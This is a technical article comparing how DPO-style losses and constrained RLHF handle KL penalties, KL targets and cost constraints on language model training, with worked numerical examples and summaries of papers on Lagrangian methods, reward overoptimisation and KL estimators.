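# Constraints in preference optimisation: DPO-style losses compared with constrained RLHF

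## The objective both methods share, and how a penalty differs from a constraint

Preference optimisation is a stage in training language models. A developer starts with a model that already writes fluent text, collects human judgements about which of two responses is better, and adjusts the model to produce more of what people preferred. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the developer first trains a separate model to score responses, then has the language model generate responses and reinforces those that score well. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method of the same name, DPO. It adjusts the language model by minimising a single loss on the human judgements, without training a scoring model or generating responses during training.

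Developers usually do not want this training to move the model too far from where it started, or to make it more helpful by making it more harmful. RLHF and DPO start from the same mathematical objective, so a comparison of how they handle these limits has to start there.

### Policies, preference pairs and reward models

A policy, written π, is a language model viewed as a probability distribution, where π(y|x) is the probability that the model gives response y to prompt x. The model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025, *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*). The reference policy, π_ref, is a copy of the model from before preference training, usually one that developers have already fine-tuned on example answers. It stays fixed while training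 changes π.

The data are preference pairs. Each consists of a prompt, two responses, and a label saying which response an annotator preferred. To turn these labels into scores, both methods usually rely on the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It assumes that every response has a hidden reward r(x, y), and that the annotator prefers y₁ to y₂ with probability

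P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Two responses with equal rewards are equally likely to be preferred. With a reward gap of 1, the higher-reward response is preferred 73% of the time, and with a gap of 2, 88%. A reward model is a neural network that estimates r. Developers fit it by maximum likelihood, minimising the average of −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)) over the pairs, where y_w is the preferred response and y_l the rejected one.

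This formula depends only on differences in reward. Adding the same constant to the reward of every response to a prompt changes no predicted preference, and Rafailov and colleagues prove that it does not change the best policy either. The formula therefore leaves the zero point undefined. This is harmless for rewards, but a limit such as "harm at most 0" is meaningless until someone defines zero.

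### The objective and its solution

Both methods measure drift with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. For distributions p and q,

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(y) log(p(y)/q(y)).

The KL divergence, KL(p‖q), is zero when p and q are identical and positive otherwise, and the order of the arguments matters. The reverse KL, KL(π‖target), averages over the policy's outputs, while the forward KL, KL(target‖π), averages over the target's. Suppose the target gives three responses a third each, and the policy drops one of them and splits its probability evenly between the other two. The reverse KL is log 1.5, about 0.41, but the forward KL is infinite because the target sometimes produces a response that the policy never does. Reverse KL therefore penalises omissions lightly and responses that the target would hardly ever give heavily, while forward KL penalises omissions heavily.

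The shared objective is to choose the policy that maximises

E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π‖π_ref),

where the expectation runs over prompts from a dataset and responses from π, and β > 0 is a fixed weight. Rafailov and colleagues give the usual reasons for the second term: it keeps the policy near the responses on which the reward model is accurate, and it stops the policy from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers. The same objective also serves when the reward comes from an automatic check of correctness instead of human preferences, as *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) points out.

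The objective has an exact solution, which takes a few lines of algebra. Fix one prompt and write J(π) for the value of the objective. Spelling out the KL term gives

J(π) = Σ π(y) [r(y) − β log(π(y)/π_ref(y))].

Since r(y) equals β log exp(r(y)/β), the reward can move inside the logarithm:

J(π) = −β Σ π(y) log[π(y) / (π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β))].

The quantity under π(y) is almost a probability distribution, except that it need not sum to one. Let Z be its sum over all responses, and define

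π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z.

Substituting π* leaves

J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π‖π*).

The first term does not depend on π. The second is never positive and is zero only when π = π*, so π* is the unique best policy. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) proves the result in this form.

The last line also shows that maximising reward with a KL penalty is equivalent to minimising the reverse KL to the target π*. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) treats that target as a Bayesian update, with π_ref as the prior and exp(r/β) as the evidence. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces the exponential form to control theory work by Kappen (2005) and Todorov (2007), which language model researchers largely rediscovered.

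The solution multiplies each response's probability under the reference policy by a factor that grows with the response's reward. The factor grows faster when β is small, so a large β keeps the policy close to the reference. A response that π_ref never gives stays at probability zero whatever its reward.

### An example with three responses

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, the reference policy gives each the same probability, and β = 1. Each response has a reward r and a cost c, which is a score for how harmful the response is.

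| Response | Reward r | Cost c | Probability under π_ref | Probability under π* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: helpful but unsafe | 2 | 1 | 0.333 | 0.665 |
| B: safe and fairly helpful | 1 | 0 | 0.333 | 0.245 |
| C: a refusal | 0 | 0 | 0.333 | 0.090 |

The last column is e², e¹ and e⁰ divided by their sum, 11.11. This policy has an average reward of 1.58 and a KL of 0.27, so its objective value is 1.31. Staying at the reference would give 1.00, and always answering with A would give only 0.90, because the KL penalty would exceed the extra reward. The objective does not yet include the cost, and two in three of this policy's responses are unsafe.

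### A weight is not a limit

A penalty subtracts a quantity, multiplied by a fixed weight, from the objective. This discourages the quantity but doesn't cap it. A constraint sets a limit that the trained policy must satisfy. The literature blurs the two. Rafailov and colleagues, for instance, describe their objective as "reward maximization with a KL-divergence constraint", though the formula contains a penalty with weight β and no limit. In the example, if annotators were surer of their preferences, so that every reward gap doubled, the same β = 1 would give a policy with a KL of 0.66 instead of 0.27. A constraint that KL stay below 0.3 would rule out the policy with a KL of 0.66.

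Harm can also enter the objective as a penalty. Subtracting twice the cost from the reward lowers A's probability from 0.665 to 0.212, and halving β at the same weight lowers it further, to 0.107. Neither probability can be worked out from the weight alone.

In *Position*, Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) build on this to make a case about deep learning as a whole. They argue that a penalty coefficient sets a trade-off rather than a level, so developers have to find a workable coefficient by trial and error, with a full training run for each attempt. In one of their tests, a classifier had to give a certain class an average probability of at least 70%. None of 20 penalty coefficients, spread over six orders of magnitude, hit that target. A method that adjusted the coefficient during training hit it for 15 of 20 step sizes taken from the same grid, and reached 84% accuracy,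 compared with 74% for the penalty run that came closest to the target. The task was small, and the paper concedes that a finer search might well have found a suitable coefficient, so the result supports the claim that penalties are laborious to tune but doesn't establish a limit on what they can achieve.

Ramirez and colleagues consider a penalty more natural than a constraint for a soft preference, or for a proxy with no obvious threshold. Drift from the reference policy fits that description fairly well, since few developers could say how much KL divergence is too much, but a ceiling on harmful output fits it badly.

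### The multiplier

With a limit d on average cost, the problem becomes: maximise E[r] − β KL(π‖π_ref) subject to E[c] ≤ d. The standard approach folds the limit back into the objective with an adjustable price, the multiplier λ ≥ 0. The result is the Lagrangian:

L(π, λ) = E[r] − β KL(π‖π_ref) − λ(E[c] − d).

The policy maximises L, and λ minimises it. If a policy breaks the limit, the bracket is positive and raising λ lowers L without bound, so that policy cannot be the solution.

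For any fixed λ the Lagrangian is the shared objective again, with the net reward r − λc in place of r and a constant added. The earlier derivation applies unchanged, and the best policy is proportional to π_ref exp((r − λc)/β). What remains is to find the right λ. Dual ascent does so by repeating two steps, which the lecture notes *Augmented Lagrangian* state in general form:

1. Hold λ fixed and find the policy that maximises L.
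2. Measure that policy's average cost and replace λ with max(0, λ + η(E[c] − d)), where η is a step size.

Some papers call this dual descent, because λ is chosen to minimise L when the main problem is a maximisation. λ rises while the policy exceeds the limit and falls when the policy is below it. In the example, suppose d = 0.1, η = 5 and λ starts at 0. The first policy gives A with probability 0.665, which is 0.565 over the limit, so λ rises to 2.83. The next policy gives A with probability 0.105. Further rounds bring λ to 2.88, where A, B and C have probabilities 0.100, 0.658 and 0.242.

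With a looser limit of 0.7, the unconstrained policy already complies, so λ stays at zero. This illustrates complementary slackness, the condition that at the solution either the constraint holds with equality or λ is zero.

The max(0, ·) in the second step keeps λ from becoming negative. Without it, the 0.7 limit in the example would drive λ to −0.16, and training would reward harm until harm reached the limit. Course slides from Carnegie Mellon University include the max whenever the constraint is an inequality, and Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization*, criticise an earlier method for leaving it out. With several limits, each has its own non-negative multiplier, as in *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026).

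If the right λ is a single number, one could in theory fix it in advance and treat it as a penalty. Huang and colleagues show that when at least one policy satisfies the limit with some margin, the constrained problem and its Lagrangian version have the same value, and training once with the optimal λ yields the constrained solution, though training with an arbitrary λ might not. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) uses the same fact to reduce a search over all policies to a search over one number.

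That equivalence holds when the search covers all probability distributions, where the problem is convex. Real training adjusts the weights of a neural network, which makes the problem non-convex, so the equivalence is no longer guaranteed. Ramirez and colleagues give the toy example of minimising cos x subject to sin x ≤ ε, for x between 0 and 90 degrees. Any fixed penalty weight puts the minimum at one end of the range, while the correct solution lies in between. Plain alternating updates of x and λ also fail on this problem and need damping to converge. Huang and colleagues add that these updates may not converge even in the convex case. A multiplier therefore keeps the stated limit in the problem but does not guarantee that training will find the solution.

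### Limits on the average and limits on every response

The example uses an expected-cost constraint, which caps the average cost over the policy's outputs but allows single responses to exceed the limit. A per-response constraint requires c(x, y) ≤ d for every response the policy can give. With d = 0, it would remove A and leave B and C with probabilities 0.731 and 0.269.

For safety, the per-response version is closer to what people mean. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) begin with it in *Safe RLHF*, which adds a learned cost model and a multiplier to RLHF. They then replace the per-response constraint with an average, because reinforcement learning offers no straightforward way to guarantee that every possible response is safe. Du, Kong and Srikant (2025) do the same in *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* and call the averaged problem a relaxation. Another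 obstacle is that a language model ordinarily gives every token some positive probability, so it never rules out any response completely. In the example, no finite λ brings the probability of A to exactly zero, and with d = 0 the multiplier would keep increasing forever.

The relaxed constraint is much weaker because it limits only the average cost across prompts and responses. A policy that always answers one prompt in ten with something like A, and never does so on the other nine, meets a limit of 0.1. If harmless responses have negative costs, as they do in the cost model of Dai and colleagues, very safe answers to easy questions can offset harmful answers elsewhere.

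Dual ascent enforces that limit only because developers can measure the current policy's average cost and adjust λ in response. RLHF makes this easy, since it samples new responses from the policy throughout training. DPO trains on a fixed set of pairs, and its loss is derived from an analytical solution to the shared objective that already includes β. That solution also assumes the policy can take any form, and Hu, He and Wipf (2024) single out this assumption in *New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization* as having non-trivial consequences. What happens to a stated limit when developers train the policy with a closed-form loss instead of a reward model and sampling?

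## KL penalties and KL targets in reward-model RLHF (2017 to 2022)

Limits on drift are older than DPO. In *Sequence Tutor*, Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016) fine-tuned sequence models using reinforcement learning, with a reward based partly on rules of music theory. They maximised E[r]/c − KL(π‖π_ref) for a constant c. Multiplying by c gives the shared objective, with c in place of β.

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, used the same idea in RLHF. They took a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 and trained it to continue book excerpts in a positive or vividly descriptive style, and to summarise news articles and Reddit posts. Annotators picked the best of four outputs, the researchers fitted a reward model r to those choices, and the policy then maximised the average of

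R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)).

The average of the log-ratio over the policy's own responses is KL(π‖π_ref), so this is the shared objective again. A response's log-ratio is the sum of its tokens' log-ratios, so RLHF systems that use proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that keeps each update small, apply the penalty token by token. If the policy gives a token probability 0.5 and the reference policy gives it 0.25, the penalty subtracts β log 2, or about 0.69β, from the reward for that token. If the two probabilities are swapped, it adds the same amount.

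Besides its usual purposes, the KL term in Ziegler and colleagues' style tasks had to keep the text coherent and on topic, because annotators judged only style.

### Why a fixed β does not fix the divergence

The best policy, π_ref exp(r/β)/Z, depends on the rewards only through r/β. Doubling every reward therefore has the same effect as halving β. The table shows this for the three-response example, with β = 1 throughout.

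| Rewards of A, B and C | Probabilities of A, B and C | KL from π_ref |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 0.5, 0 | 0.506, 0.307, 0.186 | 0.08 nats |
| 2, 1, 0 | 0.665, 0.245, 0.090 | 0.27 nats |
| 4, 2, 0 | 0.867, 0.117, 0.016 | 0.66 nats |

A nat is the unit of KL divergence under natural logarithms. For the best policy, KL equals E[r]/β − log Z. In the last row, the average reward is 3.70 and Z is (e⁴ + e² + 1)/3 = 21.0. The logarithm of Z is 3.04, so the KL is 3.70 − 3.04 = 0.66 nats.

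Ziegler and colleagues rescaled their reward model so that its scores on the reference policy's outputs had mean 0 and variance 1. This cancels the effect of doubling every reward, but two rewards with the same mean and variance can still lead to very different policies. Suppose half of the reference policy's responses score +1 and half score −1. With β = 1, the best policy has a KL of 0.33 nats. If instead one response in a hundred scores 9.95 and the rest score −0.10, the mean and variance are still 0 and 1, but the best policy gives the high-scoring response 99.6% of the time, at a KL of 4.56 nats.

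Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different KLs, which made the models hard to compare. Their runs also ended well short of the best reward available at a given KL. Longer training closed most of that gap, so the result depended on training time as well as on β.

### The adaptive controller

To make runs comparable, Ziegler and colleagues let β vary in some experiments. They chose a target KL and applied two formulas repeatedly during training:

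e_t = clip((KL(π_t‖π_ref) − KL_target)/KL_target, −0.2, 0.2)

β_{t+1} = β_t (1 + 0.1 e_t)

The first formula computes how far the current KL is from the target, as a fraction of the target, and limits the result to between -20% and 20%. The second raises β when the KL is above the target and lowers β when the KL is below it, by at most 2% per update. β stops changing only when the KL equals the target.

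In the example with doubled rewards, the target is 0.27 nats and β starts at 1. The KL is 0.66 nats, so the error reaches its cap and β grows by 2%. If the policy reaches its optimum after every change, about 30 such updates bring β to 1.8 and the KL to within 20% of the target. β then approaches 2 in smaller steps, and a β of 2 exactly cancels the doubling.

The controller makes β behave like the Lagrange multiplier on the constraint KL(π‖π_ref) ≤ d. It moves β in the same direction as dual ascent, but multiplies β by a factor instead of adding a step, so β stays positive without a max(0, ·). It also satisfies complementary slackness. In the three-response example, the KL can't exceed log 3 (1.10 nats), so a target of 2 nats would send β towards zero.

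The adaptive controller still enforces the KL target only approximately. It adjusts β after the KL has moved, the policy is rarely at its optimum when β changes, and the measured KL is an average that individual prompts can exceed. *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment* (2023) reports a run in which PPO with an adaptive controller, starting from β = 0.05, gained reward at first and then lost it midway, because the policy had drifted so far that the KL term outweighed the reward. PPO without KL control reached a higher reward at a much higher KL. The paper promotes a rival algorithm, so its PPO runs may not show the controller at its best, but such an overshoot is unsurprising when β is corrected slowly.

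Ziegler and colleagues set KL targets of 6 nats for descriptive continuations and 10 nats for positive ones, each 24 tokens long. For summarisation they kept β fixed, at 0.1 for news and 0.03 for Reddit posts. A KL of 6 nats means the policy's outputs are typically about 400 times as likely under the policy as under the reference, so the policy can differ a lot from the reference even when the controller hits its target exactly.

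"Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences" (2019) describes a bug that shows how much a policy's output can change under a KL penalty. The bug reversed the sign of the reward, but the KL term still kept the output fluent. Annotators had instructions to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, so the policy learned to produce only such text, however innocent the prompt.

Harmful behaviour can also add very little to the KL, which makes a KL target a poor substitute for a limit on harm. If the reference policy gives a harmful response once in a million times and the trained policy gives it once in a hundred, with relative probabilities otherwise unchanged, the KL is only 0.08 nats.

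### True and proxy reward as KL grows

Ziegler and colleagues used KL partly to keep the policy where the reward model could still be trusted. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how far a policy can move from its starting point before the reward model becomes unreliable. Human labels would have been too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead and called its score the gold reward. They used this model to label 100,000 pairs of responses and held back 10% for testing. They then trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the remaining labels, optimised policies against a proxy, and tracked both the proxy and gold scores.

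The proxy score kept rising while the gold score rose and then fell. With d as the square root of the KL from the initial policy, the gold score under reinforcement learning followed

R(d) = d(a − b log d),

where a and b are fitted constants. The researchers also tested best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses and keeps the one that the proxy scores highest. There the gold score followed d(a − bd), with different constants. They chose that formula from data up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats, and it went on to predict results up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats. They caution that the reinforcement learning formula probably fails near d = 0.

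Under reinforcement learning, the gold score peaks where its derivative is zero, at d = exp(a/b − 1). It returns to its starting value at d = exp(a/b), which is e times the peak's distance and about 7.4 times its KL. For best-of-n sampling, the corresponding factor in KL is 4. Larger proxy models had a smaller b, so the decline was gentler and the peak came later. Policy size mattered less, and policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL.

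None of these reinforcement learning runs used a KL penalty. In a separate test, Gao and colleagues varied the penalty, using a policy and a proxy model with 1.2 billion parameters each. At a given KL, a penalty raised the proxy score but did not measurably change the gold score. It made training settle at an earlier point on the same gold-score curve, much as stopping the run early would have. They warn that the result may be sensitive to hyperparameters. PPO also already discourages large moves away from the most recent policy, which slows drift from the initial one. The experiment suggests that, at least in this setup, the benefit of a penalty came from where training stopped, but it doesn't show that drift is harmless.

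That would favour a KL target over a fixed β if developers knew which target to choose. The best target depends on the proxy model, and finding the peak requires a gold score, which real projects don't have. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that Gao and colleagues varied the amount of preference data without finding an explicit law for its effect, and that earlier work often neglected how much divergence a given dataset can support. A KL budget chosen for one training method also doesn't transfer to another, because reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n sampling. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports a similar rise and fall for DPO-style training.

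### Estimating KL from samples

A controller or penalty needs a value for the KL, and computing it exactly would mean summing over every possible response. Developers estimate it from the responses that the policy generates. Schulman (2020), in *Approximating KL Divergence*, compared three estimators. With u = π_ref(y|x)/π(y|x), they are

- k1 = −log u
- k2 = ½(log u)²
- k3 = u − 1 − log u

The average of k1 is exactly the KL, but individual values can be negative and vary a lot. k3 is never negative, and its average is also exactly the KL because u averages to 1 over the policy's responses. k2 is never negative either, but its average differs slightly from the KL. Their values in the three-response example with the original rewards are as follows.

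| Response | Probability | k1 | k2 | k3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.665 | 0.691 | 0.239 | 0.192 |
| B | 0.245 | −0.309 | 0.048 | 0.053 |
| C | 0.090 | −1.309 | 0.857 | 1.393 |
| Average | | 0.266 | 0.248 | 0.266 |

Schulman tested k1, k2 and k3 on pairs of normal distributions. With a true KL of 0.005, the standard deviation of k1 was 20 times the true value, compared with 1.42 times for k2 and k3. The average of k2 was off by only 0.2%. With a true KL of 0.5, the average of k2 was off by 25%, while the average of k3 stayed exact and k3 had the smallest spread. *Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2025) proposes another way to reduce the noise in k1, Rao-Blackwellisation, which replaces part of the sampling with an exact average.

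An accurate estimate of KL can still produce an inaccurate penalty, because training uses the gradient, the direction in which to change the policy. A small change to the policy alters an estimator's average by changing both the estimate for each response and how often the policy gives that response. Subtracting the estimate from the reward captures only the change in frequency, because the algorithm treats rewards as fixed numbers, while adding the estimate to the training loss and differentiating it captures only the change in the estimates. Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, warn that adding the estimate to the loss usually gives the wrong gradient, so training does not enforce the intended penalty.

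For k1, the first effect averages to zero because probabilities always sum to one. k1 therefore gives the correct gradient when placed in the reward, but in the loss it adds only noise, with no penalty on average. k2 is a biased estimate of the KL, but differentiating ½(log u)² for a whole response confirms that it gives the correct gradient in the loss. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) chose k2 for that reason and because the exponential in k3 became unstable over whole responses.

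Placing k3 in the loss produces a different penalty. For a response of one token, the average gradient is −Σ π_ref(y) ∇log π(y), which is the gradient of the forward KL, KL(π_ref‖π). If A, B and C were single tokens, this penalty with β = 1 would give them probabilities of 0.647, 0.220 and 0.133, fairly close to the reverse-KL solution. The results differ more when the reference policy gives a response zero probability. If a fourth such response had reward 3, the reverse KL would keep it at zero, but the best policy under the forward KL would produce it 39% of the time. Real models give every token some probability, which makes the difference smaller, but the forward KL still does less to prevent outputs that the reference almost never produces.

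Putting the KL term in the loss is common. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), an algorithm from DeepSeek, generates several responses to each prompt and scores each one against the group's average. Its standard form puts the KL term in the loss, as Lambert (2025) notes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, and the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) writes that term using the k3 estimator.

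Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, tested all four combinations of k1 or k3 in the reward or the loss on two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, using automatically checked maths problems. Training collapsed with k3 in the reward and was unstable at several values of β with k1 in the loss. The other two combinations were stable, and k1 in the reward consistently beat k3 in the loss. At β = 0.05, its average relative gain for Qwen2.5-7B was 6% on maths tests and 19% on science tests, which were outside the training subject. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the gains were 16% on maths and 4% on science. The experiments measured accuracy on exam-style questions, so they don't show which version better preserves a model's safety behaviour.

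### What became of the penalty

Many recent training runs reward answers that pass an automatic check. This weakens one argument for a KL term, because a reliable checker stays accurate as the policy drifts. The policy may still forget other skills, however, and training recipes now differ in how they use the KL term.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) keeps the KL term in the loss but periodically replaces the reference policy with the latest policy, because the policy can move far from its starting point over thousands of steps. Resetting the reference makes the penalty much looser. In the three-response example, if we train to the optimum at β = 1, reset the reference and train again, we get the same policy as training once from the original reference at β = 0.5. Its KL from the original reference is 0.66 nats, but the second round penalises only its KL from the new reference, which is 0.12 nats.

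GRPO also changes the effect of β. As the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* defines it, GRPO divides each group's scores by their standard deviation, so doubling all rewards no longer changes the policy. This division also makes the KL penalty's strength relative to the original reward vary by prompt. With a pass-or-fail reward, the standard deviation is about 0.5 on a prompt the policy solves half the time and 0.1 on one it solves 1% of the time, so the penalty is about five times weaker on the harder prompt.

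*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) keeps the KL penalty but corrects the k3 estimator. It weights the estimate by the ratio between the current policy's probability and that of the slightly older policy that generated the response, which makes the gradient unbiased. DeepSeek credits this change with more stable training.

*Aryabhata 2* (2026), a recipe for science and maths reasoning, drops both the KL term and the reference policy. Its developers say two H100 processors did not have enough memory for both the policy being trained and the reference policy. They still clip each update, which limits the size of a step but not the total drift. Their choice reflects their hardware limits more than it shows whether the penalty helps.

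Training can deteriorate without the KL term. In *Target Policy Optimization* (2026), GRPO without a KL penalty got worse over training when the only reward came at the end of a response and was rare. The penalty in these experiments measured distance from the policy that had just generated the data, because the models were trained from scratch and had no fixed reference. Shah and colleagues likewise found that KL terms stabilised training on responses from outdated versions of the policy, even at β = 0.005. In both cases the penalty mainly stabilised optimisation, and neither experiment set a limit on how far the final policy could move.

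## DPO and its variants build the penalty into the loss (2023)

DPO is derived from the analytical solution to the shared objective, so it does not need to estimate the KL from samples. The resulting loss on preference pairs already includes the penalty.

### From the best policy to a loss

The solution π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β)/Z(x) gives the best policy for any reward. Rafailov and colleagues use it in the opposite direction, to find the reward for which a given policy is best. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

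r(x, y) = β log(π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x).

Z(x) is a sum over every possible response to the prompt, so computing it for a real language model is hopeless. But it depends only on the prompt, and the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between the rewards of two responses to the same prompt. In that difference the two β log Z(x) terms cancel:

P(y_w preferred to y_l) = σ(β log(π*(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)) − β log(π*(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x))).

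In the three-response example with β = 1, A's probability rises from 0.333 to 0.665 and B's falls from 0.333 to 0.245. The logarithm of the ratio of new to old probability is 0.69 for A and −0.31 for B. The difference is 1, which is the reward gap between A and B. Adding the cancelled term, log Z = 1.31, to A's 0.69 recovers A's reward of 2.

To get a loss, Rafailov and colleagues replace π* with the policy in training and fit it by maximum likelihood, exactly as one fits a reward model. Write

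h = log(π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)) − log(π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x))

for the extra preference, in log-odds, that the policy has for y_w over y_l compared with the reference policy. The DPO loss is the average of −log σ(βh) over the pairs. At the start of training π equals π_ref, so h is zero for every pair.

The quantity β log(π/π_ref) now replaces the reward model, and Rafailov and colleagues call it the implicit reward. They prove that it can represent any preferences that a Bradley-Terry reward can, because shifting any reward by a suitable constant for each prompt turns it into the implicit reward of some policy. The proof assumes that the policy can be any probability distribution, so it does not cover restricted policies.

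### What β does in the loss

β appears in the DPO loss only as a multiplier of h. Suppose annotators prefer y_w to y_l 73% of the time, which corresponds to a reward gap of 1. The loss on that pair is then lowest at h = 1/β. At that minimum, the policy's odds of y_w against y_l are 2.7 times the reference policy's odds when β = 1, and e¹⁰ (about 22,000) times when β = 0.1. A small β therefore allows the policy to move far from the reference, as it does in RLHF.

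β also affects the size of each update. The gradient raises log π(y_w) and lowers log π(y_l), with weight βσ(−βh). The weight is β/2 at the start and shrinks as the policy separates the pair. In the experiments of Rafailov and colleagues, a simpler loss without this weighting could make the model degenerate.

DPO does not compute a KL divergence during training, because the reverse KL is an average over the policy's own responses and DPO generates none. It evaluates log-ratios only for the two responses in each pair, so a developer must sample from the policy separately to measure how far it has moved from the reference. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) points out that such a loss keeps the odds between the two responses near the reference odds but does not keep either response's probability near its reference value.

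Suppose the data contain only the pair A and B, and h = 1. One policy with h = 1 leaves C at a probability of 0.333 and gives A 0.487 and B 0.179. Another gives A and B a tenth of those probabilities and C 0.933. Both policies have the same DPO loss, but their KLs from the reference are 0.07 and 0.81 nats.

Rafailov and colleagues' recipe samples both responses in each pair from the reference policy, π_ref. Developers who reuse a public dataset often lack the model that wrote its responses. In that case, Rafailov and colleagues first fine-tune a model on the preferred responses and use that model as π_ref, which reduces the mismatch between the reference and the data.

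### Divergences that allow the same inversion

DPO's derivation starts from a reverse-KL penalty. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Reverse KL*, extended it to a family of other penalties and called the method f-DPO. With u(y) = π(y)/π_ref(y), an f-divergence is

D_f(π, π_ref) = Σ π_ref(y) f(u(y)),

where f is convex and f(1) = 0. Choosing f(u) = u log u gives the reverse KL, and f(u) = −log u gives the forward KL, KL(π_ref‖π). The Jensen-Shannon divergence, which compares both policies with their average, also belongs to the family.

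Dividing by a constant, as in the DPO solution, is the wrong way to normalise most of these policies. That approach gives the best policy as π_ref times the inverse of f′ at r/β, divided by a normalising constant. Under the forward KL, this formula would make a response with reward 2 half as likely, relative to the reference, as one with reward 1. Inverting the formula also leaves the constant inside f′, where it cancels only if f′ is a logarithm. Wang and colleagues object to the computation needed to estimate the constant, but this is a lesser problem than the incorrect normalisation.

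Their working derivation treats the rules of probability as constraints. One multiplier, ν, makes the probabilities sum to one, and a multiplier μ(y) ≥ 0 for each response keeps its probability from going negative. (Wang and colleagues write λ and α(y) for these.) Setting the derivative to zero gives

r(y) = βf′(u(y)) + ν − μ(y).

ν is the same for every response to a prompt, so it cancels in a comparison, just as β log Z did. μ(y) can differ between responses and would spoil the cancellation. By complementary slackness, though, μ(y) is zero whenever π(y) is positive. The inversion therefore works if the best policy never gives any response zero probability. Wang and colleagues ensure this by requiring that π_ref be positive everywhere, that f′ be invertible, and that f′ be undefined at u = 0. For the divergences they admit, f′ falls without limit as u approaches zero, so dropping a response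 entirely never pays.

| Divergence | f′(u) | Does the inversion work? |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | log u + 1 | Yes |
| Forward KL | −1/u | Yes |
| Jensen-Shannon | log(2u/(1 + u)) | Yes |
| α-divergence, 0 < α < 1 | (1 − u^(−α))/α | Yes |
| Total variation | ½ or −½ | No, f′ is not invertible |
| Chi-squared | 2(u − 1) | No, f′ is defined at u = 0 |

A chi-squared penalty can make it impossible to recover a response's reward from the policy. In the three-response example with β = 0.25, the best policy under this penalty gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.833, 0.167 and 0. For A and B, βf′ differs by 1, which is the correct reward gap. For B and C, it differs by only 0.25, although the true gap is again 1. Any reward for C up to 0.75 would lead to the same policy, so the policy doesn't determine C's reward.

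For the admitted divergences, the loss is −log σ(βf′(u_w) − βf′(u_l)), where u_w and u_l are the ratios for the preferred and rejected responses. The forward KL gives

−log σ(β[π_ref(y_l)/π(y_l) − π_ref(y_w)/π(y_w)]),

and the Jensen-Shannon divergence gives

−log σ(βh − β log[(1 + u_w)/(1 + u_l)]).

In both, f′ has an upper bound, so making the preferred response more likely soon stops reducing the loss. Any large gap has to come from making the rejected response less likely.

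The strength of the penalty at a given β depends on the divergence. With β = 1, the forward KL gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.647, 0.220 and 0.133, while the Jensen-Shannon divergence, as Wang and colleagues define it, gives 0.845, 0.119 and 0.036. Close to the reference policy, this Jensen-Shannon penalty is half as strong as either KL. Doubling its β changes the probabilities to 0.666, 0.226 and 0.108, close to those under either KL.

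### What the other divergences trade away

Wang and colleagues tested the losses on a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model with Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. Accuracy is apparently the share of test pairs that the trained model ranked correctly. To measure diversity, they sampled 25 responses per prompt and calculated self-BLEU, the word overlap between those responses. Lower self-BLEU means more variety.

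| Divergence | Accuracy | Entropy | Self-BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | 67.19% | 12.25 | 0.880 |
| Jensen-Shannon | 66.80% | 12.31 | 0.878 |
| α = 0.3 | 59.77% | 12.85 | 0.849 |
| α = 0.5 | 61.72% | 12.90 | 0.841 |
| α = 0.7 | 57.42% | 12.98 | 0.839 |
| Forward KL | 54.30% | 13.01 | 0.834 |

The forward KL increased diversity but lowered accuracy substantially, given that guessing would rank half of the pairs correctly. Jensen-Shannon barely reduced accuracy but also barely increased diversity. Accuracy rises between α = 0.3 and α = 0.5 although the general trend is down, which suggests noise of a couple of points. Because the comparison has only one setting per divergence, it can't separate the effect of a penalty's shape from that of its strength.

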